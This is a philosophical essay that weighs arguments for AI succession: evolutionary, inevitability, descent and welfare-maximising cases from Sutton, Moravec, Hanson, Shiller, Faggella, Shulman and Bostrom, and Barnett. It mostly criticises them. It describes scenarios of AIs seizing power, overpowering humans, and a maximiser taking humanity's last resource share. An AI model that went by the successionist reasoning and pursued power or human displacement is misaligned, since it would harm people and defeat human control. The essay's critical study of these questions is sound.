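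### From "is" to "ought"

A reader replied to the e/acc notes with a story about a woman who has cancer. Her doctor declines to treat it because, he says, the will of the universe is that she should die and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body should nourish younger organisms. Even if the chemistry he explains to her is all correct, it doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. The same step occurs in the third premise of the evolutionary argument. A successionist can defend the premise by holding either that "better" means "more evolved", or that goodness is something else, such as happiness or knowledge, and evolution reliably leads to more of it.

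In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacked the claim that "better" means "more evolved". His main example was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". If the claim were true, asking whether a more evolved way of behaving was better would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question is sensible, and people disagree about the answer. Moore also noticed that Spencer didn't hold the view consistently, since he wrote elsewhere that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. That makes pleasure what matters, and evolution at most a clue to where we might find it.

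Later philosophers found a gap in Moore's reasoning. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, yet both terms refer to the same substance. Goodness and evolutionary advance might likewise be the same thing. However, chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and successionists would need evidence that goodness is evolutionary advance. They would also have to address the cruelty and parasitism that evolution has produced.

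In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had been Darwin's best-known public defender, granted that our moral feelings evolved but pointed out that our immoral ones did too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. Evolution may explain how both tendencies arose, but it gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. Huxley also wrote that people who appeal to evolution to justify getting rid of the weak must, if they are consistent, regard a physician as a "mischievous preserver of the unfit."

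Darwin had discussed this question more than twenty years earlier and had conceded more. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate those who would once have died of smallpox, so that weak members of society survive and have children. He thought this must injure the human race, as careless breeding injures farm animals. His evidence was thin, and he quoted with little protest another writer's insulting comparison of the Irish with the Scots. But he did not conclude that people should stop helping the weak. He argued that sympathy grew out of the social instincts, and that we could not suppress it, even on rational grounds, without damage to "the noblest part of our nature". He accepted that a surgeon may harden himself during an operation, because he is acting for his patient's good, but thought that deliberately neglecting the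 helpless would be a great and certain evil, done for a benefit that might never arrive.

Darwin thus accepted that selection among human beings could improve the stock, but denied that this settled what people should do. His conclusion relied on a moral judgement, since "noblest", his word for the part of our nature that sympathy belongs to, is not a biological term. The opposite conclusion also requires a moral judgement.

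### Whether selection leads to better things

The other defence of the third premise is the factual claim that evolution reliably produces more of what is good. Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people about this, because "fittest" suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he observed, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

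In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the philosopher Mary Midgley called this mistake the escalator fallacy, the belief that evolution is a single steady ascent that carries life up to human beings and will carry it on to something higher. She traced the idea to Lamarck and Spencer. In Darwin's theory, life is more like a bush whose branches grow in all directions as local conditions allow, and none of them is the top. Sutton's four ages and his phrase "the next step" both fit the picture of steady ascent. Nietzsche, despite his contempt for the weak, had also denied that evolution necessarily leads to anything higher.

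Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that cyanobacteria have existed for roughly three billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Neither has anything like general intelligence, which may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Klotz compares a whole group of species with a single species of ape, and primates as a group have lasted for over 50 million years. But it still shows that simpler creatures do not regularly give way to cleverer ones. Klotz also rightly separates survival value from moral value, since horseshoe crabs do not deserve to inherit the Earth just because they have lasted so long.

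Humanists and many successionists worry most that selection might favour minds that lack whatever makes life good. Nick Bostrom described two ways this could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, people have moved their minds onto computers and can replace parts of them with standard modules that do arithmetic, planning or conversation more efficiently. Those who replace the most work the fastest and outcompete the others. If the modules aren't conscious, the result could be a highly complex society with nobody in it whose life could go well or badly. In the other, the competitors may remain conscious, but they give up humour, love, games and art. These helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but they might stop being an advantage if minds could prove their qualities more easily, for instance by letting an auditor inspect them.

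In their e/acc notes, Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry about unconscious successors. They propose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and they think "zombie" intelligences would therefore lose to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and even if it is true, Bostrom's second scenario remains possible, because a conscious being that only works could outcompete one that also writes poetry. A successionist who cares about the quality of successors' lives therefore has a reason to interfere with selection. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could reliably do so. Sutton distrusts central control and would presumably reject a singleton, so he would need another way to influence selection.

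Huxley said that social progress means checking the cosmic process at every step, so that as many people as possible become fit to survive. Some of his first critics complained that he had cut human beings off from the rest of nature. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, cites a reviewer who found the division close to St Paul's doctrine of nature and grace. Huxley answered in the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) with the example of a gardener, who is as much a product of nature as the weeds are but still has to keep them out.

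John Dewey drew a different lesson in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that fitness is always fitness for some environment, and that the human environment includes laws, habits and ideals. A ruthless man may therefore do badly in a society that punishes ruthlessness. The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Buyers, courts and regulators help determine which ones spread, so people who restrain AI are part of the selection process rather than interfering with it.

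Stephen's *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) raised a more practical objection to Huxley's call to set man against the cosmos, which was that man might lose. Many successionists similarly doubt that any attempt to hold back AI would succeed, and they use this as a separate argument for their view.

### The argument from inevitability

Sutton gave Patel the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
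2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession, either to AI or to human beings whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps.

Only the first step describes the present, and it has to stay true until researchers build superintelligence. The others are predictions. Sutton used to be more careful about them. In his slides, he asks whether human-level AI will inevitably happen and answers no, because we might destroy ourselves first. "Very probably, say 90%", he adds, with a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 10% for never. He may well be right about steps 2 and 3, and he has also underestimated progress. In the same slides, he predicts that a computer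 will become world champion at Go in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. Still, a conclusion that depends on several likely steps can be much less likely than any one of them. If each of the four had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 66%. They probably aren't independent, so that figure only illustrates why "inevitable" is too strong.

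The lack of a common point of view matters less than Sutton supposes. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They needed consensus only on that one point. AI is a harder case, because a country that gives up a powerful technology might lose a great deal to its rivals, whereas it loses little by giving up a refrigerant. That makes an agreement difficult but not impossible.

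The fourth step is the weakest as a general law. The most intelligent people in a country seldom hold most of its wealth or power, because property, votes and armies put power in other hands. But the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be far larger than any gap between two people, and humans have overwhelmed other animals largely through intelligence, so the step may be true of the machines Sutton has in mind. Even then, it supports only control succession, because it concerns only who will hold power. Humans might then live well, live badly or die out, and Sutton's conclusion also allows for the new rulers to be augmented humans.

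Sutton himself does not think that a good outcome follows, even if all four steps are true. He told Patel that the possible futures include bad ones, and that he was asking how we should feel about what is coming. On other occasions he has been less guarded. According to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of a lecture there, he said that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession.

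If succession is inevitable, people have no duty to prevent it for ever, because nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible. They may still have a duty to delay it. Doctors, for example, cannot prevent death, but a large part of their work is postponing it. If succession would kill everyone alive at the time, a delay of fifty years would let most of today's adults live out their lives.

People who expect machines to gain power may also have a duty to influence what form that takes. Critics of the ancient Stoics, who believed in fate, raised what they called the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Chrysippus replied that your recovery and your calling the doctor may be fated together. A forecast that machines will gain power likewise doesn't settle what people will do beforehand, and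 how good the result is may depend on that. Patel similarly argued that someone living under the last tsar could be quite sure that Russia needed change, but should still have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks.

Earlier in the interview, Patel had worried about how fast great power might pass to machines that nobody fully understands, and Sutton had given two answers. The first was that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, which suggests that they would lose little if machines took over. But rulers have always needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even people without political influence some protection. Machines that could fill all three roles would remove that protection. Sutton's second answer was that people who think the present is good will distrust change, and that he thinks the present is "pretty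 bad". His slides suggest a better answer. In them he proposes to shape succession through social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms that would make sure sharing power with AIs works out well.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton suggested that change should be voluntary and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. If it is inevitable, people couldn't prevent it by refusing, though they might still have a say in the terms.

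### The argument from descent

The last argument appeals to the feelings that make people protective in the first place:

1. Advanced AIs will be our descendants.
2. Parents should want their descendants to flourish, even when the descendants are very different from them and surpass them.
3. So we should want AIs to flourish, and should not stop them from taking our place.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the idea famous in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that our genes, after billions of years of competition, had brought about their own defeat by producing creatures that could pass on their culture to machines. These "children of our minds" would be free of the slow pace of biological evolution. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like aged parents. Moravec thought that little need be lost, since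 our artificial offspring could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* (1999), he added that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

In a 1994 *Scientific American* article titled "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that we must make sure their work is not wasted. But those creatures were trying to eat and stay alive, not working on a project that we could complete or abandon. Even if we owe them something, human children could carry on their legacy as well as machines could.

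Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that AIs are literally our descendants, though many people object that a program with no DNA can be a child only metaphorically. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing caused and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause more of the same. Genes are one way to produce descendants, but Hanson says humans have for hundreds of thousands of years changed mostly through culture, which spreads without any change in DNA. He counts AIs as descendants because they now inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist at the same time, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even different ones, and he places future AIs among the descendants.

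Hanson accepts that his definition of a descendant is very broad. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble is technically your descendant. So is a computer virus you write, or a stranger's novel that imitates yours. He thinks these are mostly poor descendants because their lines soon die out or carry few of our features. But being a descendant in so broad a sense can't matter much morally. A swindler with a thousand imitators has a thriving line of descendants but no reason to wish them well. One reader objected in a comment on the post that Hanson had given no argument for caring about descendants in his sense. Instinct and tradition have taught us to care about human offspring, and calling machines our descendants doesn't make us care about them in the same way. Hanson also observes that evolved creatures indulge their descendants, but this again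 describes what is, and his argument requires a claim about what ought to be.

One of his own criteria counts against replacement. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. Human children and grandchildren are descendants on any definition, so AIs that pushed them aside would do very badly on the third criterion. An AI can also be both a descendant and a rival. One that a company builds next year will exist at the same time as most people now alive, and may compete with them for work, land and electricity.

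Cultural inheritance still has some moral weight. Adoptive parents owe their children as much as biological parents do, and people reasonably care whether their language, their craft or their scientific work will outlive them. But adoptive parents have this duty because they have taken responsibility for a child who depends on them, not because the child will come to resemble them. A carpenter may be delighted that an apprentice has learned everything he knows, but that doesn't give the apprentice a claim to the carpenter's house. People who want their culture to last also have a reason to protect the humans who practise it.

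Parents owe their children care, an education and growing independence, but they don't owe it to anybody to have children. If machines are like our children, then, no machine has a claim on us to build it before it exists. Klotz argues that if we do build minds that can suffer or flourish, we are responsible for making sure that they can live well, and he regards this as a reason for caution. Parents also have duties to the children they already have, and giving the family home to the cleverest child while evicting the others is hard to reconcile with parental love.

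The comparison with children also supports teaching AIs good values. Patel told Sutton that a parent should not plan for his son to become president, but should try to give him values that would lead him to behave decently if he did. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that people teach their children honesty without having settled what true morality is. Sutton granted that we try to teach children general principles, though he expected them to develop values that seem strange to their grandparents. The two men came closer to agreement here than anywhere else in the interview. A successionist who thinks of AIs as children has no grounds to object to attempts to give them good values, and has some reason to insist on such attempts.

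Sutton does have grounds for objecting to the ownership of AIs. In his slides, he warns against enslaving them, both because slavery is wrong and because superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. If AIs have wills that others could override, a humanist should take this objection seriously. But people can refuse to enslave AIs without handing them the government, as parents do with their children. People who are unsure whether they can treat a new mind decently can also put off creating it.

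Philosophers disagree about what grown children owe their parents. Some say children owe gratitude, or repayment for years of care. Jane English argued in 1979 that they owe no such debt, and that their duties come from continuing love and friendship. If the gratitude account is right, our mind children would owe us support in our old age. Moravec hoped for something similar, and suggested in *Robot* that people could build tame superintelligences to look after them for a time. If English is right, we could count on support only if the machines cared about us. Neither account permits children to take what their parents still need. Children ordinarily inherit when their parents die, and the law forbids them to hasten the death. Parents can hand over their property early, but they risk being mistreated afterward, as King Lear was when he divided his kingdom between two of his daughters and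 they shut him out in a storm.

Of these arguments, only the evolutionary one supports the conflict claim, and only if it treats success in the struggle as conferring a right to survive. Anyone who believes that the winners deserve to live must believe it of human winners too, which is why Darwin and Huxley could discuss the question in terms of asylums and physicians without mentioning machines. A successionist who means only that evolution tends to produce better lives is ranking outcomes, and must explain why the machines' lives would be better. Sutton does not rank anyone in his forecast, so a humanist could accept all four steps and still work to protect the people who will have to live through them. The argument from descent gives us a reason to extend care to machines, but no reason to withdraw it from human beings unless someone adds Moravec's proviso that we should bow out when we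 can no longer contribute. The proviso makes a person's place in the world depend on usefulness, a rule few families would accept for grandparents, and with it the argument does contradict humanism.

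## The claim that successors would realise more value

If artificial minds could live much better lives than humans do, or if the resources that now support one person could support a hundred such minds, a future full of them might contain far more good than a human future. This is the most serious argument for succession, because it is based on the total amount of good, regardless of who has it, rather than on admiration for strength or a guess about where history is going.

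The moral theory that fits this argument best is total utilitarianism. It takes each being's welfare, meaning how well that being's life goes for it, and adds the figures up. If w₁ is the first being's welfare, w₂ the second's and so on, the value of an outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and the right act is the one that makes V as large as possible. A unit of happiness counts the same in a duke, a dairy cow or a computer. The theory also counts beings who will exist only if we create them, so people can raise V by adding happy lives as well as by improving the lives there are. Ten billion people with 10 units of welfare each make a total of 100 billion, while a trillion beings with 1 unit each make a trillion. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), because a big enough crowd of barely worthwhile lives outweighs any given population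 of excellent ones. A total utilitarian might therefore prefer successors who were each worse off than we are.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

One can reach a similar conclusion without total utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), relies on a principle about future generations that people with quite different moral theories could accept. His argument runs:

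1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the defects that afflict human beings.
3. If we can make later generations much better off at a "comparatively low cost" to ourselves, we ought to, even when this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could turn them into better lives than humans can.
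5. So we should bring about our own extinction and devote those resources to artificial creatures.

The second premise relies on evolution having shaped our bodies and minds for survival rather than happiness. We age, want things we cannot have, and are often cruel to each other, but a designer of successors would have no reason to copy these traits.

Shiller defends the third premise by appealing to a duty most people recognise, not to benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Burning fossil fuels for economic gain seems wrong for this reason. But a different energy policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so it would produce different people. Those who live in the hotter world can't complain that we made them worse off, because under the other policy they would never have been born. If burning the fuels is still wrong,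 it must be because we chose a population with less well-being over one with more. Shiller infers that the same reason applies when we could make the future better than it would otherwise be. He adds that nearly every large policy helps later generations in some ways and harms them in others, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

This reasoning is persuasive where somebody will exist whatever we do and we are choosing who. The condition of "comparatively low cost" is harder to meet. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children or raising artificial ones until no humans are left. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring. But many people want children more than almost anything else. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what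 we do would seem pointless to us if we knew that humanity would end soon after our deaths. Artificial successors might keep some of this work worthwhile, such as writing novels, which they might still read, but they would have little use for our cancer research.

Shiller's ban on force creates another difficulty, because voluntary extinction requires nearly everyone's agreement for generations. If even a few communities went on having children, their descendants could repopulate the world. Shiller says that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't claim that extinction is a duty or that anyone may prevent people from having children. A successionist who wanted to guarantee extinction would have to give up these limits.

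Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections did them good, and that the human mix, which includes cancer, cruelty and bad judgement, is unlikely to be ideal. The second is that medicine could improve human beings instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and that improved humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He argues that artificial minds could vary much more than we do, and adds that a small number of humans could survive in their own communities for diversity's sake. With that concession, his argument supports giving humans a small share of the world rather than extinction.

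### Faggella's flame

Faggella reaches a similar view by comparing conscious life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it. He thinks we should care mainly about the flame, and that somebody or something else will eventually have to carry it, since no species lasts for ever in its present form. He calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future path of life. He requires it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience.

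Faggella's other main idea is that higher minds have access to higher goods. A snail cannot enjoy a string quartet or understand a proof, and it doesn't know what it is missing. Faggella thinks we are in the same position relative to minds above ours, and that most of what is valuable in the universe is still unknown to us. If he is right, a future that remained human would lack goods we cannot list.

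Faggella's conditions exclude many possible successors. A machine that killed us would put out the flame if it were unconscious or spent eternity repeating a single trivial task. He has called the present race between AI companies reckless, so one can share his goal and still want to slow those companies down. The metaphor also doesn't explain why humans should give way instead of carrying on beside their successors, since lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Shiller's claim that resources are limited.

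Faggella sometimes makes claims about what successors deserve, as well as how much value they would realise. In *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, he introduces his podcast series, which includes an interview with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, as one about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". But a being could do a lot of good by ruling without deserving to rule, just as a lottery winner could give his money to hospitals without having deserved to win.

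### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gains far more happiness from anything we give it than we lose. Under utilitarianism, we would have to give it everything we have, and finally our lives, to maximise total happiness. Nozick thought this was absurd and concluded that utilitarianism must be wrong.

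A utilitarian could once answer that utility monsters do not exist, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that engineers might one day build them. The paper uses the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It distinguishes this from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because of its higher moral status. It is controversial whether any being could have a higher moral status than a human, but super-beneficiaries would raise the problem even if all minds had the same status.

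Some of the routes they describe involve only the number of minds and the resources each one needs. People could copy a digital mind as fast as they could build the hardware to run it. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. These factors don't simply multiply, because faster minds need more hardware.

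Other routes to greater well-being depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull our pleasures. They might also make pleasures more intense than any we know. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favoured extreme pains more than extreme pleasures, and designers need not copy that imbalance. If well-being is getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of those too.

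There are so many routes that the argument holds even if several fail. But a reader objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that the original paper conflates the claim that one digital mind could outweigh one human with the claim that a great many could outweigh us collectively. Fast copying supports only the second. A total utilitarian has no reason to care about the difference, because only the sum of value matters on that view. The difference is important to anyone who thinks, as T. M. Scanlon does in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that we should compare people's claims one at a time. On such a view, a million minds that would each gain a pleasant afternoon have no claim that outweighs one human's claim to stay alive.

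Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose a state taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, and digital minds qualify on equal terms. If they multiply quickly, an equal payment must shrink until humans cannot live on it. If officials instead spend the money where it buys the most life, they will choose a year for a digital mind over a day for a human. And if every adult mind has a vote, digital minds will soon outvote humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that we would have to favour humans or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Such limits needn't be discriminatory, since governments would surely also restrict human reproduction if a machine could make a baby every few minutes from cheap materials.

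### Dividing the resources

Suppose that a unit of resources produces 1 unit of welfare if it goes to humans and 1,000 if it goes to successors.

| Division of the resources | Human welfare | Successors' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All to successors | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% to successors, 0.01% to humans | 0.0001 | 999.9 | 999.9001 |

The yield of 1,000 to 1 is invented, but Shulman and Bostrom do propose the division in the last row. They estimate that a total utilitarian would find it about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries, which agrees with the table. They also suggest that by ordinary human standards it might be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything.

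The table doesn't support that second figure. In it, humans who keep 0.01% of the resources have only 0.01% of the welfare they could have had. Shulman and Bostrom assume that extra wealth does people less and less good, and that digital minds will make the world astronomically rich. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, a share of 0.01% would be a hundred times everything humanity has now, enough for most people to live very well. After only tenfold growth, the same share would be a thousandth of what we have now, and most people would starve. The compromise is therefore attractive for a distant and very rich future, but it would be deadly if applied early in the transition.

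A strict maximiser would still prefer to take the last share. It would gain 0.0999 units, a tiny fraction of 1,000 but about a thousand times what the share is worth to the humans. In a civilisation spanning many galaxies, a 0.01% share might support trillions of happy minds, and a total utilitarian would have to count them.

The best reason for a maximiser to leave us our share is that it might be mistaken about ethics. Suppose it is 99% sure of total utilitarianism but thinks there is a 1% chance that wiping out humanity would be a grave wrong, equivalent to losing 10 units of welfare. Taking the share then has an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.0999, or about 0.099, and an expected loss of 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, so it should leave the share alone. Philosophers dispute whether a wrong and a loss of welfare can be put on one scale, as this calculation requires. But when the successors have so little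 at stake, even slight doubt can be enough. Shulman and Bostrom also mention the value of avoiding conflict, though that helps us only while we have enough power to cause trouble. They think such a bargain would be much harder to keep than to describe.

### Barnett on the case for delay

People who worry about AI often give a utilitarian reason for slowing it down. The future could contain an immense number of good lives, an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of them, and a delay of a few years would lose few by comparison. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If slower development makes AI safer, the case for delay looks overwhelming.

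Matthew Barnett, a researcher and co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this reasoning relies on a hidden preference for the human species. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to have a good future. AIs that killed or overpowered us might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, and if they were conscious and happy, the immense number of good lives would still come about. Each human generation already dies and leaves the world to others. Barnett says that anyone who calls the AI case an equal catastrophe must either assume that human lives matter more or show that the AIs' lives would contain less value. He thinks that advocates of delay seldom try to show this.

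Barnett says that killing everyone would be a disaster for the people who died, but he weighs this against the harm that delaying advanced AI would do to those same people. Advanced AI might cure ageing and many diseases, and about 60 million people die every year. He concludes that someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has good personal reasons to want advanced AI sooner. This part of his case depends on AI serving people who are alive now, so a humanist could accept it, and it doesn't support succession.

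Barnett's critics reply that the claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours is also a strong one, and that calling people speciesist doesn't prove it. We know that humans are conscious and that many of them care whether others suffer. AIs that had seized power against their makers' wishes would have goals that nobody chose, and most possible goals don't involve making anybody happy. Barnett answers that such AIs might be much better or much worse than us, and that without evidence we should suspend judgement.

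But suspending judgement favours delay. Suppose that a human future is worth 1 and that an AI future is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Both have an expected value of 1. If we first find out which it would be, we can hand over if the AI future is worth 2 and otherwise keep the human future, which raises the expected value to 1.5. Human extinction would remove that choice. By Bostrom's estimate, waiting would lose almost none of the future's total value, so a total utilitarian should want to wait even if he doesn't care about the human species. The case for delay therefore need not be speciesist, contrary to Barnett's charge. However, this argument supports waiting only for as long as we might learn something useful, and people alive today would lose years of their own lives by waiting.

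### Whether the successors would be conscious

All these arguments fail if the successors feel nothing, unless welfare is possible without consciousness. Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious and defends this in a footnote. He argues that artificial networks already reproduce some of what neurons do, and that if neurons control all our actions, enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement should act as we do. We think other animals have experiences because they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and he thinks we would feel considerable pressure to say the same of such machines.

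The argument has some force for a machine that copies the workings of a brain, but less for a language model, which may produce humanlike sentences by a very different process and has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their working assumption was that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Some neuroscientists think consciousness depends on being alive, and if they are right, even a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom note the opposite problem, that several theories, taken literally, would count extremely simple systems as conscious.

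In the resource example, if there were only a 1% chance that the successors were conscious, giving them everything would have an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units, against 1 unit for humans. A strict maximiser of expected value would accept a 99% chance of a universe with nobody conscious in it. Most people would think this reckless, and it seems a good reason not to trust expected totals when we cannot undo the decision. If humans survive, some lives will certainly matter, whether or not machines are conscious. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds, but he warns that this doubt does not affect the moral question, since better science might one day remove it.

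### Comparing welfare between kinds of mind

The figure of 1,000 to 1 also assumes a common scale. Economists usually represent a person's preferences by a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers. The numbers show how strongly she wants one thing compared with another, but the units are arbitrary. If u is a correct function for her, so is 1,000u + 5, because both predict the same choices. We therefore cannot infer from two beings' choices that one wants something a thousand times as much as the other.

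One remedy is to rescale everyone's utility function so that each being has an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this would mostly rule out beings with superhumanly strong preferences, but would also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. They think we would need to look at psychological features, such as the emotion that accompanies a desire, to judge how strong the desire is. We do this fairly well with other humans because our brains and faces are similar, but we might not know what to look for in a mind built on different principles.

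This difficulty is greater for claims that successors would have better experiences than for claims that they would have more of them. If engineers copied a human brain into a computer and ran a hundred copies through different happy lives, we could reasonably say that those lives contained about a hundred times as much happiness as one of them, provided that the copies were conscious. Faggella's higher goods are the hardest case. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. No human being knows the pleasures of a superintelligence, so only the successors could judge, and they would be judging their own case. We shouldn't dismiss their testimony, but we might be unable to distinguish it from skilful persuasion.

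A related doubt concerns minds whose desires are easy to satisfy. On a simple preference theory, a galaxy full of minds that each wanted a red button pressed once, and got their wish, might be worth more than all of human history. Few successionists would welcome that future. If they reject it because such lives are empty, they are judging by human ideas of a worthwhile life, and they need some assurance that the successors they favour would share enough of those ideas.

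### People who exist and people who might

Person-affecting views hold that an act can be better or worse only by being better or worse for somebody. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If a couple decide not to have a child, no child is worse off as a result. On this view, the welfare of a million new minds cannot make up for a single existing person's death, because nobody would have missed that welfare if those minds had never been created. We would have no duty to build super-beneficiaries, and we would have a duty not to build them if they were going to harm existing people.

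A strict version of this view has the troubling implication that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born in two hundred years, since our policies will determine which people are born. It would also give us no reason to avoid creating minds in constant agony, so some philosophers adopt an asymmetric version, which counts a miserable life as a reason against creating someone but doesn't count a happy life as a reason in favour. Others give existing people's welfare extra weight but still count everyone else's. In the resource example, human welfare would need more than 1,000 times the weight of the successors' welfare for humans to be the better use of the resources.

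Even the strict version of the person-affecting view protects humanity less than humanists might hope. Under this view, a takeover that kills people is wrong, but Shiller's gradual extinction is permissible, though not required, because everyone alive dies of old age and nobody is worse off. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they are existing people too, so the view no longer gives us priority over them. Nicholas Agar drew the natural conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010) that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would overwhelm their own.

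### People as containers

Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing only the liquid they hold. By that standard, breaking one cup and filling a larger one would be an improvement. Faggella's torch metaphor is open to the same objection, since the torch matters only for the flame it holds. A mother whose child has died doesn't think that another, happier child would make up for the loss, and she isn't mistaken.

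Utilitarians can reply that they value happiness because it is good for the person who has it. That fairly describes their motives, but their theory still permits any exchange that raises total happiness. The complaint is strongest where succession would kill or dispossess people, because succession then treats people who have plans and attachments as replaceable. It is much weaker against choosing what kind of beings come after us, because a human child who hasn't been conceived has no plans yet, and we don't replace anybody by not conceiving one.

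Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a theory that tries to capture why minds are not interchangeable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed it mainly to work out what an AI should care about when people can copy, pause or merge it, but he applies it to humans too. An agent u judges an outcome by

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the well-being of each being i, and c(i) is the degree to which that being carries the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and traits. If c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the agent is an egoist. If c is 1 for everyone, the agent is a utilitarian, who would willingly let any slightly happier being take its place. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

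To measure c, he divides a pattern into pieces of information and splits the credit for each piece among all the beings that carry it. If a thousand identical copies of one mind each have a well-being of 1, each copy has a c of 1/1,000, so their total value is 1, the same as the original alone. A total utilitarian would put the total at 1,000. An eigenist therefore has no reason to fill the world with duplicates. An AI that shares only widely available knowledge with you is also a poor substitute for you, even if it is very happy.

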